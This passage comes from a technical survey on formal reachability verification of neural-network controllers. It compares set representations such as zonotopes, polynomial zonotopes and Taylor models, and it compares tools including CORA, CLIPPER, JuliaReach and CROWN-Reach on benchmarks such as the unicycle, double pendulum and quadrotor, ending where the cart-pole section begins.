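Suppose the initial set is a square with sides of length 1, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around its centre. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on one corner. The smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2, and the box's corners contain no reachable states. The next step rotates the whole box, including the empty corners, and the upright box around the result has sides of length 2. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides of length (√2)⁸ = 16.

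In general, a turn by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the sides by cos φ + sin φ. The table shows the total growth over a full circle.

| Angle between boxes | Number of boxes | Growth of each side |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 |
| towards 0° | without limit | 535 |

For small angles, each turn multiplies the sides by about 1 + φ, so the total growth over a full rotation approaches a factor of e^(2π), about 535. Shorter steps between boxes make the enclosure larger. This example has no controller, so the growth does not come from losing the input's dependence on the state.

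The unicycle produces slanted sets of positions, although it does not rotate them rigidly. For example, if the robot drives for one second at a heading of 45 degrees and its speed is uncertain by ±0.1 m/s, its possible positions form a line 0.2 metres long. The upright box around this line has sides of 0.14 metres, and two of its corners lie 0.1 metres to the side of the robot's path. If a tool passes this box to the network, it also has to account for the steering commands at those corners, which the robot cannot reach.

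Zonotopes can represent slanted sets because their generators are arrows that can point in any direction. Rotating these arrows introduces no approximation error. But zonotopes are convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points), so they cannot match the shape of a bent set.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Suppose a robot starts at the origin with a heading of 0.5α₁ radians and drives 2 + 0.1α₂ metres in a straight line, where α₁ and α₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Its possible end points form a curved band, part of a ring around the origin. If we approximate cos z by 1 − z²/2 and sin z by z, the end point is

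x = 2 + 0.1α₂ − 0.25α₁² − 0.0125α₁²α₂
y = α₁ + 0.05α₁α₂

This is a polynomial zonotope with two factors. At α₁ = 0, the robot ends between (1.9, 0) and (2.1, 0). With α₂ = 0, it ends at (1.75, 1) when α₁ = 1 and at (1.75, −1) when α₁ = −1. Any convex shape that contains these last two points also contains their midpoint, (1.75, 0), which the polynomial zonotope leaves out because its x is at least 1.9 at y = 0.

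The general form is

{ c + Σᵢ (α₁^e₁ᵢ · α₂^e₂ᵢ · …) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ : every α and β between −1 and 1 }

where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are generators, and the exponents e are whole numbers. The factors α can appear in several terms and link them. Each β scales only one generator, so these terms together form an ordinary zonotope. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) introduced this compact form and gives operations on it whose cost grows at most polynomially.

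The bend in the example is large because the heading is uncertain by half a radian. In the benchmark, the initial uncertainty is only ±0.005 radians, which bends the set by about a tenth of a millimetre over ten metres, so curvature matters little unless the enclosure of the heading grows much wider. The slanted generators and the shared factors are probably more useful.

### How CORA takes the set through the loop

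*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that CORA uses, which passes the set through the network one layer at a time.

1. **Apply the weights.** CORA multiplies the centre and the generators by the weights and adds the constants to the centre. The exponents do not change, and this step is exact.
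2. **Bound each neuron's input.** The sizes of the generators give an interval from l to p that contains the input. A term with only even exponents, such as α₁², counts as lying between 0 and 1.
3. **Choose a polynomial for each neuron.** On the interval from l to p, a quadratic function g replaces the activation function. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no replacement.
4. **Insert the set into g.** The squares and products of the α terms remain in the set as new generators. Products that involve a β become new independent generators.
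5. **Add the error.** CORA bounds the difference between the activation function and g from below and above, and adds this interval as one more independent generator for that neuron.

Step 5 is unavoidable for a sigmoid. As Xie and Alanwar show, no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the sigmoid's graph.

For the ReLU, one choice in step 3 is

g(z) = p(z − l)² / (p − l)²

which is flat and zero at the lower end and meets the ReLU at the upper end. Between −1 and 1 this is the degree 2 Bernstein polynomial that POLAR can also use. On a lopsided interval it does worse than a straight line, as the error intervals show.

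| Range of the neuron's input | Error with a straight line | Error with the quadratic g |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | ±0.25 | ±0.125 |
| −1 to 9 | ±0.45 | ±0.93 |

Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error. For sigmoid and tanh neurons, they found that fitting g to ten sample points usually gave tighter sets than using a Taylor polynomial.

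The network's output set is still expressed in the factors α of the state set. CORA stacks the two sets so that state and input share these factors, just as x = s and u = −s shared the symbol s in the opening section.

CORA replaces the plant's differential equation with a Taylor polynomial plus a remainder. The polynomial keeps squares and products that the linearised version used for cruise control would move into the remainder.

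Polynomial zonotopes resemble Taylor models, but their error bound is a zonotope, which can slant and turn with the system, instead of a box aligned with the axes. Kochdumper and colleagues give this as one reason the error bound grows more slowly than in Taylor models. In 2022 their method verified the unicycle in 3 seconds. The published times for JuliaReach and Sherlock were 93 and 526 seconds, measured on other machines.

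### Order reduction

The squares in step 4 quickly increase the number of generators. Inserting a set that has h generators with α factors into a quadratic function keeps those generators and creates up to h(h + 1)/2 new ones. Starting from one generator for each of the unicycle's four state components, three such steps produce 14, 119 and 7,259 generators. Merging terms with the same exponents lowers the counts to 14, 69 and 494, which is still too many to carry through 50 control periods.

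Tools therefore use order reduction. As in the cruise-control analysis, they replace small generators with a box, which causes some wrapping. In the two-factor example, we can replace the terms −0.0125α₁²α₂ and 0.05α₁α₂ by a box:

x = 2 + 0.1α₂ − 0.25α₁² + 0.0125β₁
y = α₁ + 0.05β₂

The band becomes slightly thicker but stays curved. If −0.25α₁² were replaced as well, the box would have to allow the term's full range, from −0.25 to 0, at every heading. The set would then lose its bend and include the unreachable point (1.75, 0).

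In both cases the set loses information about what caused a deviation. The numbers β₁ and β₂ no longer depend on the robot's heading, so later steps cannot cancel them against other effects of that heading.

The loss was small when Xie and Alanwar measured it on networks with 200 tanh neurons per layer, where each layer adds about 200 error generators. Limiting the set to 128 independent generators reduced the area of input space they could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points.

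### Writing the loop as an optimisation problem

The combinatorial tools from the opening section describe several time steps with one set of constraints. *OVERT* (2021) encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between piecewise-linear functions. For example, a chord of the cosine over an interval of length 0.2 stays within 0.005 of the curve. With a ReLU network, the whole loop then consists of piecewise-linear relations.

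A mixed-integer program can express these relations exactly. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and p, where l < 0 < p, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ p·b,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

with b equal to 0 or 1. If b = 1, the constraints force y = z, and if b = 0, they force y = 0. Similar yes-or-no variables select the segment for each plant term. The solver then finds the largest and smallest value of each state component. If it finds no solution in which the system reaches a bad state, the original system cannot reach one either.

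With the tool OvertPoly, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) extends this idea to terms with several variables. For the unicycle's term x₄ cos x₃, one can lay a grid over the ranges of x₃ and x₄, divide its cells into triangles, and choose a lower and an upper bound at each grid point. Two flat surfaces then enclose the term over each triangle, and a finer grid brings them closer together.

The number of cases is hard to manage because every time step needs its own copy of the network and of the plant's segments, and in the worst case each binary variable doubles the number of combinations. The encodings also require piecewise-linear activation functions, which excludes sigmoid and tanh networks. Both tools use Euler steps, so their proofs cover only the discretised plant.

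### CLIPPER: flat bounds and splits in the middle

CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, keeps OvertPoly's grids but gives up the exact encoding. It encloses each plant term between just two flat surfaces over the whole box of states that the term can receive. Any slope a is allowed. For a lower bound, CLIPPER picks a slope and shifts the surface to the height

b = the smallest value of L(q) − a·q over all grid points q

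where L is the grid's lower bound. This guarantees that the surface a·x + b lies below the term everywhere in the box. The slope affects only the tightness, and CLIPPER can improve it with gradient steps.

CLIPPER computes linear bounds on the network with a method from the same family as CROWN. It then chains the bounds across all time steps, so the state at step 50 lies between two linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances. These calculations are simple matrix operations, and a graphics processor can do many of them in parallel. A preliminary pass that bounds the state with a box at every step supplies the ranges over which CLIPPER builds the surfaces.

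If the result is too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by dividing the range of a neuron's input, or of a state component at any time step. For instance, it might divide the heading at step 15 into two halves and analyse the trajectories through each separately. Since every trajectory passes through one of the halves, the proof is complete if both analyses succeed. Splitting helps because flat surfaces fit much better over short ranges. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap between two parallel lines enclosing cos z is at least 0.12, but for z between 0 and 0.5 it can be only 0.03.

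CLIPPER chooses a split by using gradients to estimate how much each candidate would improve the final bound. It never split a neuron on the competition benchmarks. In the preliminary pass for the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 ReLUs had inputs that could change sign, so the network was almost linear over the states considered, and most of the relevant error came from the plant.

### Results on the Euler version of the unicycle

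Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on the same computer, with these results for the unicycle.

| Tool | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | zonotope-based sets | 13.3 s |
| CLIPPER | linear bounds with splitting | 79.1 s |
| OvertPoly | mixed-integer program | 3,941 s |
| OVERTVerify (the verifier from *OVERT*) | mixed-integer program | 16,348 s |
| immrax | intervals | inconclusive |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds and Taylor models | inconclusive |

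CLIPPER is about 50 times faster than OvertPoly and 200 times faster than OVERTVerify, which took four and a half hours. CORA is six times faster than CLIPPER and gives the smallest final set. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports that OvertPoly performs better than CORA on a set of benchmarks, but on the unicycle benchmark CORA is about 300 times faster.

CROWN-Reach verified the benchmark with the real plant in the 2026 competition. It has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its source code for the Euler comparison. Its failure in that comparison is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the sampled system.

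The paper attributes CORA's advantage on the unicycle, and on a navigation robot with the same equations of motion, to CLIPPER's use of boxes. The reachable set rotates with the robot's heading, so the boxes accumulate wrapping error. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more often, which takes time. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper isolates it. CORA also uses curved approximations where CLIPPER uses flat ones, and either difference could account for the result. Running CLIPPER with slanted sets and the same flat bounds would test the effect of the boxes alone.

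In one of two experiments on other parts of CLIPPER's design, the plant terms are broken into elementary functions, such as the cosine, and each is bounded separately. Without any splitting, this reduced the volume of the unicycle's set at step 15 by a factor of about 3.3 but took seven times as long. Because the set has four dimensions, its width in each dimension shrank by a factor of only about 1.35 on average.

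The other experiment allowed splits only in the starting set and stopped after 96 subproblems.

| Benchmark | Splits | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | at any step | 108 s | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | starting set only | 86 s | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | at any step | 2,619 s | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | starting set only | 2,272 s | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting at later steps takes 15 to 25 percent more time and reduces the volume by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, which is only 8 or 9 percent per dimension. Most of CLIPPER's speed therefore seems to come from replacing the mixed-integer program with linear bounds.

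### Why a Taylor polynomial fails on a wide set

CORA and the Taylor model tools approximate the plant with Taylor polynomials. Xie and Alanwar note that every tool that entered the competition's category for nonlinear plants in the last five years does the same. A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at one point, so it is very accurate near that point, but a reachability tool needs one polynomial that is accurate across the whole set.

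The Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²), is smooth for every real x, but its Taylor series about x = 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest singularity, and this function has singularities at the complex numbers x = ±i/5, where its denominator is zero. For |x| > 0.2, the nonzero terms of the series grow instead of shrinking. At x = 1, the term of degree 10 has magnitude 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, although the function never exceeds 1 for real x.

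With degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the function's true range, while a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide. The Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at 11 points spread over the whole input interval, more densely towards the ends.

Let w be half the width of the range and d the distance from its centre to the nearest singularity. As the degree N increases, the errors behave roughly as follows:

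Taylor: (w/d)ᴺ
Chebyshev: ρ⁻ᴺ, with ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²)

The formula for ρ applies to a singularity directly above or below the centre in the complex plane. If w is larger than d, the Taylor error grows with the degree. But the Chebyshev error shrinks as the degree rises, whatever the width, because ρ is always greater than 1. Wider sets still need a higher degree, roughly in proportion to w/d.

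Controllers contain functions of this kind when they use sigmoid gates. A gate σ(x/τ) switches smoothly from one mode of control to another as x passes zero, and a smaller τ makes the switch sharper. Its nearest singularities are at iπτ and −iπτ, so for a range centred at m the distance is

d = √(m² + π²τ²)

The value of d is smallest at m = 0, where the controller switches. With τ = 0.1, it is only 0.31 there. For tanh gates, π/2 replaces π.

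The next table gives the largest error for an ordinary sigmoid between −4 and 4, where w = 4 exceeds d = π. It includes Bernstein polynomials, which ReachNN and POLAR use.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

### Closed loops, and cases where the choice hardly matters

Xie and Alanwar ran the same polynomial zonotope method with Taylor and then Chebyshev polynomials, changing nothing else, to test how the type of polynomial affects reachable sets. Switching to Chebyshev changed the result for two specifications from unknown to proved. Both concern an oscillator with two state variables and no neural network. The damping contains the term 1/(1 + x₁²) in one and a sigmoid gate with τ = 0.25 in the other. The state had to stay between −3.2 and 3.2 for 100 steps and end between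 −0.5 and 0.5. With degree 4, the Taylor enclosures blew up at steps 17 and 21, while the Chebyshev enclosures lasted all 100 steps and satisfied both requirements.

The starting sets in these two tests were too large for one method but not for the other, and the largest sets the two methods can handle are close in size. The table shows how much wider the starting set can be with the Chebyshev version at degree 4.

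| Nonlinear terms | Chebyshev limit divided by Taylor limit |
|---|---|
| Polynomials only | 1.00 |
| Gravity in a planetary orbit | 1.02 |
| Sine (pendulum) | 1.07–1.16 |
| 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Sigmoid gate | 1.09–1.16 |
| TORA with sigmoid and tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |

If the plant contains only polynomials, polynomial zonotopes represent it exactly, and the two versions return identical sets. Sines and cosines have no singularities, so their Taylor series always converge, and Chebyshev polynomials can at most double the width. The orbit's gravity term has its singularity on the real line, where the set can never contain it, and both methods perform about equally well. ReLU networks have kinks instead of complex singularities and show no gain in the closed loop.

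The unicycle combines a sine, a cosine and a ReLU network, so switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials would probably gain little. Xie and Alanwar found little gain on the published problems they tried, including TORA with two networks and cruise control with a tanh network. The Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved every specification, and their sets agreed to eight digits. For TORA with the sigmoid network, the Taylor version failed only when the starting set was about 76 times as wide, and the Chebyshev version failed at about 102 times.

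A user of Taylor polynomials can also split the starting set. For the oscillator with 1/(1 + x₁²), the Taylor version needed only two pieces to cover a set close to the largest the Chebyshev version could handle. Tighter remainder bounds for the Taylor version also reduced the Chebyshev version's advantage in the closed loops. The Chebyshev version handled sets 33 to 38 percent wider in early runs, but only 9 to 22 percent wider after the bounds were tightened.

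At degree 8 and above, the two versions fail at the same starting width on the oscillator with the gate. In simulations, the true sets stay small and eventually shrink to a point, but both enclosures explode once the box the method carries from step to step is about 1 wide. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the wrapping effect, which arises because the method puts a new axis-aligned box around the errors at every step. They expect removing this limit would require a representation whose axes turn with the set.

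## Double pendulum and quadrotor: dividing the initial set, and what it costs

If an enclosure is too loose for a proof, a user can divide the initial set into smaller sets and analyse each one. For the double pendulum, JuliaReach uses 72 pieces and CROWN-Reach uses 225. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach uses 1,024 pieces and takes almost an hour, while CORA reports no division and takes half a minute.

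### The two benchmarks

The double pendulum is the single pendulum with a second link and ball on top of the first. A network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons sets a torque at each joint. With the benchmark's parameters and δ = θ₂ − θ₁, the equations of motion given by Sasaki and colleagues become

2θ₁'' + θ₂'' cos δ = (θ₂')² sin δ + 4 sin θ₁ + 8T₁
θ₁'' cos δ + θ₂'' = −(θ₁')² sin δ + 2 sin θ₂ + 8T₂

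Each equation contains both accelerations, and solving for them requires dividing by 2 − cos²δ. When the links are in line, the torque T₂ adds 16T₂ to the upper link's acceleration and subtracts 8T₂ from the lower link's, so an error in one torque affects both links.

Both angles start between 1 and 1.3 radians and both angular velocities between 1 and 1.3 radians per second, so the pendulum leans far over and is still falling. The benchmark has two controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". The less robust one acts every 0.05 seconds and must keep all four quantities between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The more robust one acts every 0.02 seconds and must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The second test is stricter, so we can't tell from the results which controller is better.

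The quadrotor has twelve state variables: three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. Each position and velocity starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the angles and rates start at zero. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons sets the thrust and two torques. It must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds and keep it there, so the range of possible altitudes must shrink in width from 0.8 to 0.12.

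The quadrotor has many equations, but their structure makes them easier to handle. The yaw rate stays at zero because no torque acts about the yaw axis and two of the moments of inertia are equal. While the craft is level, its vertical acceleration is the thrust command divided by the mass. The position does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation, so it affects the motion only through the network.

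### JuliaReach: converting between two kinds of set

JuliaReach uses Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Schilling and colleagues convert between the two at every sample.

1. **From Taylor model to zonotope.** The constant and linear terms carry over exactly. A box replaces the squares, products and remainder.
2. **Through the network.** The output zonotope usually has many generators. JuliaReach reduces them to one per input plus a box, which loosens the set.
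3. **From zonotope to Taylor model.** This step is exact, because the generators become linear terms and the box becomes the remainder. A zonotope with more generators would generally have no exact equivalent.

Schilling and colleagues illustrate the first step with the Taylor model

x = 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁²
y = 1.2 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.6s₂²

where s₁ and s₂ lie between −1 and 1. Each square term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the conversion replaces it by 0.3 ± 0.3:

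x = 2 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ ± 0.3
y = 1.5 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ ± 0.3

The original set has x = 1.7 at s₁ = s₂ = 0, but the new one allows anything from 1.7 to 2.3 there.

Schilling and colleagues use the converted state set only as input to the network. For the plant, they keep the previous Taylor model of the state and attach the new control inputs to it, so the conversion does not affect the dependencies between the state's components. A cruder method would start the next period from the converted set, or even from a box around it.

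It is less clear how well the link between the state and the new input survives. Schilling and colleagues write that the method preserves most dependencies between control periods, but their formula gives each input its own symbol and does not tie these symbols to the state's. If the symbols are separate, the plant solver has to combine every state with every input, as in the interval calculation for x' = u. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* describes this kind of interface as only a partial remedy for the lost dependencies. Schilling and colleagues divide the unicycle's starting set to reduce "the dependency uncertainty in the initial states".

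### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds computed backwards

CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN, which immrax also uses, and encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models from the solver Flow*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the network part. If a ReLU's input y lies between l and p, with l < 0 < p, then

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ p(y − l)/(p − l)

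for any slope α between 0 and 1. For y between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75y + 0.75.

The calculation starts at the network's output and works back to its input, replacing each neuron by one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the lower line for those with a negative coefficient. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

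Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

F(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, x + 1)

The second ReLU's input is never negative, so its output equals x + 1. The first ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3. Replacing the first ReLU with its upper line gives F(x) ≤ 0.75(2x + 1) + 0.75 − (x + 1) = 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 1. Replacing it with its lower line gives F(x) ≥ α(2x + 1) − (x + 1), which depends on α.

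| Method | Lower bound on F | Upper bound on F |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for the two neurons | −2 | 3 |
| Backward, α = 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Backward, α = 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Backward, α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| True range | −0.5 | 1 |

The intervals are loose because they don't account for both neurons having the same input x. In the backward calculation the two x terms partly cancel, and with α = 0.5 they cancel completely in the lower bound. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

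The bounds are functions of the state, so a tool can substitute the state's Taylor model into them and keep the linear part of the input's dependence on the state. CROWN-Reach's developers have not yet published details of how their tool does this.

### What a smaller piece gains

The final enclosure is the union of the pieces' enclosures, so errors from different pieces do not accumulate. How much dividing the initial set helps depends on how fast each piece's error shrinks as the piece gets narrower.

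The remainder of a degree N Taylor polynomial scales as the set's width to the power N + 1, so halving the width divides the remainder by 4 for a linear polynomial and by 16 for a cubic one. A ReLU's error only halves, but it disappears in pieces that don't contain the kink. In the small network above, the piece with x between 0 and 1 has no kink.

The error from losing the link between state and input also shrinks only in proportion to the width of each piece. In the one-variable example x' = u with u = −x(kh), this error produced a half-width of 58 after ten periods. Dividing the initial set into P equal pieces reduces the error for each piece to about 58/P. Bringing the total half-width down to 0.1 takes about 580 pieces after ten periods and about 33,000 after 20.

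If d quantities start uncertain, dividing each of their axes into m pieces gives mᵈ pieces in total. The next table gives the approximate number of pieces needed to make an error ten times smaller by dividing all axes equally.

| How the error shrinks | d = 1 | d = 4 (double pendulum) | d = 6 (quadrotor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the width (lost link) | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| With its square (linear approximation) | 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
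| With its fourth power (cubic approximation) | 2 | 10 | 32 |

Splitting therefore works best for methods that already approximate smooth functions well, and worst for those that lose the link at each sample.

Dividing the initial set can also fail. Schilling and colleagues tried Sherlock on a double pendulum with a network modified to suit that tool. Sherlock, which handles networks with several outputs only approximately, stopped after the first control period. Even with each axis cut into 30,000 parts, it diverged after seven periods. A full grid at that resolution would contain 8 × 10¹⁷ pieces.

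### Which axis to cut

Users can reduce the number of pieces by dividing only the axes that most affect the result. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing an axis. The first halves the longest side of the box. The second uses the linear bound the tool has just computed and halves the axis with the largest product of coefficient and width. Suppose the bound is 5x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₁ has width 0.1 and x₂ has width 0.8. The first rule cuts x₂, which accounts for 0.08 of the bound's variation, while the second cuts x₁, which accounts for 0.5. The second rule usually works better, though not always. The symbolic-zonotope method can make a similar choice because it keeps the starting set's symbols through the whole loop.

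When the set is cut only where a proof fails, the failed attempts also take time. If every cut makes two pieces, k final pieces require 2k − 1 runs. Xie and Alanwar counted these runs when they compared Taylor with Chebyshev polynomials on the oscillator with the damping term 1/(1 + x₁²). For three increasingly wide starting sets, the Taylor version needed 2, 3 and 4 pieces (3, 5 and 7 runs), and the Chebyshev version needed 1, 2 and 3 pieces (1, 3 and 5 runs). The Taylor version therefore took 3 times as many runs on the narrowest set but 1.4 times as many on the widest. These tests had only two state variables, and the method always cut the variable with the wider range. If several directions need cutting at once, each further level of cutting can multiply the number of pieces by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables.

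Many of the pieces also require redundant computation. In JuliaReach's analysis of the unicycle, the sets from different pieces overlapped soon after the start, because the controller steered them all to roughly the same states. The tool still had to follow each piece separately to the end.

### The 2026 results

The table leaves out immrax, because the competition report mentions no results from it on these benchmarks.

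| | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s, 225 pieces | verified, 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown, 9.5 s |

On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach is twelve times faster than JuliaReach, although it uses three times as many pieces. Much of the difference may come from parallel computing. CROWN-Reach can analyse pieces simultaneously, so its 67 seconds on the server's 64 cores could mean up to 4,300 seconds of processor time. JuliaReach analysed its 240 TORA pieces one after another. If it did the same here, each of its 72 pieces took about 11 seconds, and 64 cores could in principle finish them in two rounds, or about 23 seconds.

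JuliaReach also takes much longer on each piece than it did on TORA, at about 0.57 seconds per control period compared with 0.014. Its developers set the plant solver's error tolerance to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulum, compared with 0.03 for TORA's ReLU task, and used a higher polynomial degree in time for the pendulum. Their rewritten Taylor model libraries reduced the total time from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes.

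For the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeds only if the positions and velocities start between −0.004 and 0.004, a hundredth of the required range in each of the six dimensions. Covering the whole starting set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes. Verifying them one after another, at 9.5 seconds each, would take about 300,000 years. Larger boxes might work in some places, but the proof for the small box avoids the main difficulty, which is shrinking the enclosure enough to fit in the goal. The small box's altitude range starts with a width of 0.008, so the enclosure can grow to fifteen times that width and still fit. From the full starting set, the enclosure has to shrink to less than a sixth of its initial width.

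### Why the order reverses

CORA is the fastest tool on the quadrotor but the only one of the three without a proof for the pendulum. The quadrotor has more state variables and would be expected to be harder, so the two benchmarks are probably difficult for different parts of the analysis.

The tool settings suggest that the pendulum's error comes mainly from the plant. JuliaReach needed a very tight tolerance for the pendulum, whereas its developers chose 0.1 for the quadrotor. The pendulum's equations contain a quotient, squared velocities and sines, and all four state variables start in intervals of width 0.3. Splitting the initial set reduces the plant remainders quickly, and with four uncertain variables the number of pieces stays manageable.

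The quadrotor seems difficult mainly at the samples, when the network updates the input. CROWN-Reach divides each of the three position axes into eight parts and one of the velocity axes into two. Since position affects the motion only through the network, the 512-fold division of position can help only with bounding the network and its effect. The loop also runs for 50 periods instead of 20, so there are more samples at which a method can lose part of the link between state and input. CORA's polynomial zonotopes (zonotopes whose factors can be multiplied together) represent state and input with the same factors. The enclosure can then shrink along with the true set, and CORA avoids the extra computation of dividing six axes.

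No published experiment tests this explanation. CORA's "unknown" result on the pendulum may also reflect the strategy its developers chose. They do not report splitting the initial set there, and the run ended in less than six seconds. They did use recursive splitting on a navigation benchmark, which took 412 seconds. With similar effort, CORA might verify the pendulum too.

CORA's quadrotor proof is worth checking because Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that CORA's enclosure for a quadrotor left out simulated trajectories. CROWN-Reach proved the same 2026 benchmark using a different method, which makes the verdict more likely to be correct.

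### Fixed-size Taylor models on a graphics processor

Graphics processors are fast when they can apply the same operation to many arrays of the same size. Ordinary Taylor models suit them badly, because the number of terms changes during the calculation and grows quickly with the number of variables. The tool DiffReach, from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, fixes the form in advance:

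c + Az + Bτz + I

Here z contains the symbols for the starting state and one for time, τ is the time within the step, I is the error interval, and c, A and B contain numerical coefficients. The term with B is optional. For a 72-dimensional state, A has 5,256 entries, while a full set of quadratic terms would need 194,472. The error intervals must cover the curvature that this form leaves out.

Like immrax's polytope method, DiffReach runs CROWN with the same slope for both bounds, which together form a linear Taylor model. In the small network above, using the slope 0.75 for both lines of the first ReLU gives

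F(x) = 0.5x + 0.125 ± 0.375

The lower bound is now −0.75 instead of −0.5, but the result still depends on x, and the plant solver can use it directly.

On one consumer graphics card, DiffReach took 0.14 seconds to compute reachable sets for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 in total. The six-quadrotor run covered 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, and its position enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of positions in 100,000 simulations. In another test, on discrete-time network models, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that bounds all time steps jointly, but its sets were slightly looser.

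These times are not comparable with the competition's. The six quadrotors started with an uncertainty of only 0.05 in position and velocity, and DiffReach has no published result on the competition's quadrotor.

Splitting takes less time on parallel hardware, as two of the experiments show. On one task, cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume from 92 to 28, while the time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The other experiment used a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables and uncertain joint velocities.

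| Robot arm | Width of the hand's vertical range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

With 512 pieces, the calculation takes only seven times as long as with one, but more than 40 percent of the excess width remains. Halving nine of the ten uncertain velocities just once already produces 512 pieces. A faster processor reduces the time per piece but doesn't change how quickly the number of pieces grows as more velocities are halved.

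Long runs also remain difficult. When the developers extended a test with a network-controlled quadrotor to five times its original duration, 42 percent of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the initial ranges of the three angles into eight pieces in total lowered this to 24 percent.

### Falsifying with one enclosed trajectory

Proving a violation takes only one starting point, so the amount of computation does not multiply with the number of uncertain quantities. For the more robust pendulum controller, JuliaReach starts from the corner where both angles and both velocities are 1.3 and finds a violation within 18 of the 20 control periods. JuliaReach's and CORA's developers both plot the run by its angular velocities, which suggests that the controller pulls the links back too fast.

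Both tools compute an enclosure of this run, as CORA did for the airplane. The enclosure grows only from rounding and approximation errors, and it proves a violation once all of it lies outside the permitted region. For example, if the limit is −1.5, a velocity enclosure from −1.62 to −1.60 proves a violation, but one from −1.52 to −1.48 is inconclusive.

A thin set is much easier to follow than a wide one. Even the crude interval calculation for x' = u, which multiplies the width by 1.5 each period, would turn a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ into only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ after 20 periods. JuliaReach could therefore loosen its tolerance from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 and finish in 0.4 seconds, about 2,000 times faster than its proof for the other controller.

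CROWN-Reach reports a simulation from the same corner but does not mention an enclosure, so that simulation alone is slightly weaker evidence. The enclosed run from JuliaReach, however, is conclusive.

Finding the starting point can be the harder part. CORA tries random ones first, and JuliaReach's developers chose the corner themselves. Li and colleagues describe a more systematic search in the network verifier behind CROWN-Reach. It begins with many candidates and computes how far each is from violating the property. It then moves each candidate in the direction that reduces this margin fastest. If a candidate leaves the permitted starting set, the search moves it back to the set's edge.

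## Cart-pole: what happens to the error when the network is sampled five hundred times

A cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart, which has to move back and forth to keep the pole upright. The competition's version has only four state variables, yet no sound tool has verified it for the whole starting set. Its network runs every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, a total of 500 evaluations, while no other benchmark in the competition needs more than 50.

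### The benchmark and its results

The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂, the pole's angle x₃ from upright, and its rotation rate x₄. With the parameters that Sasaki and colleagues give, and u for the network's output, the equations are approximately

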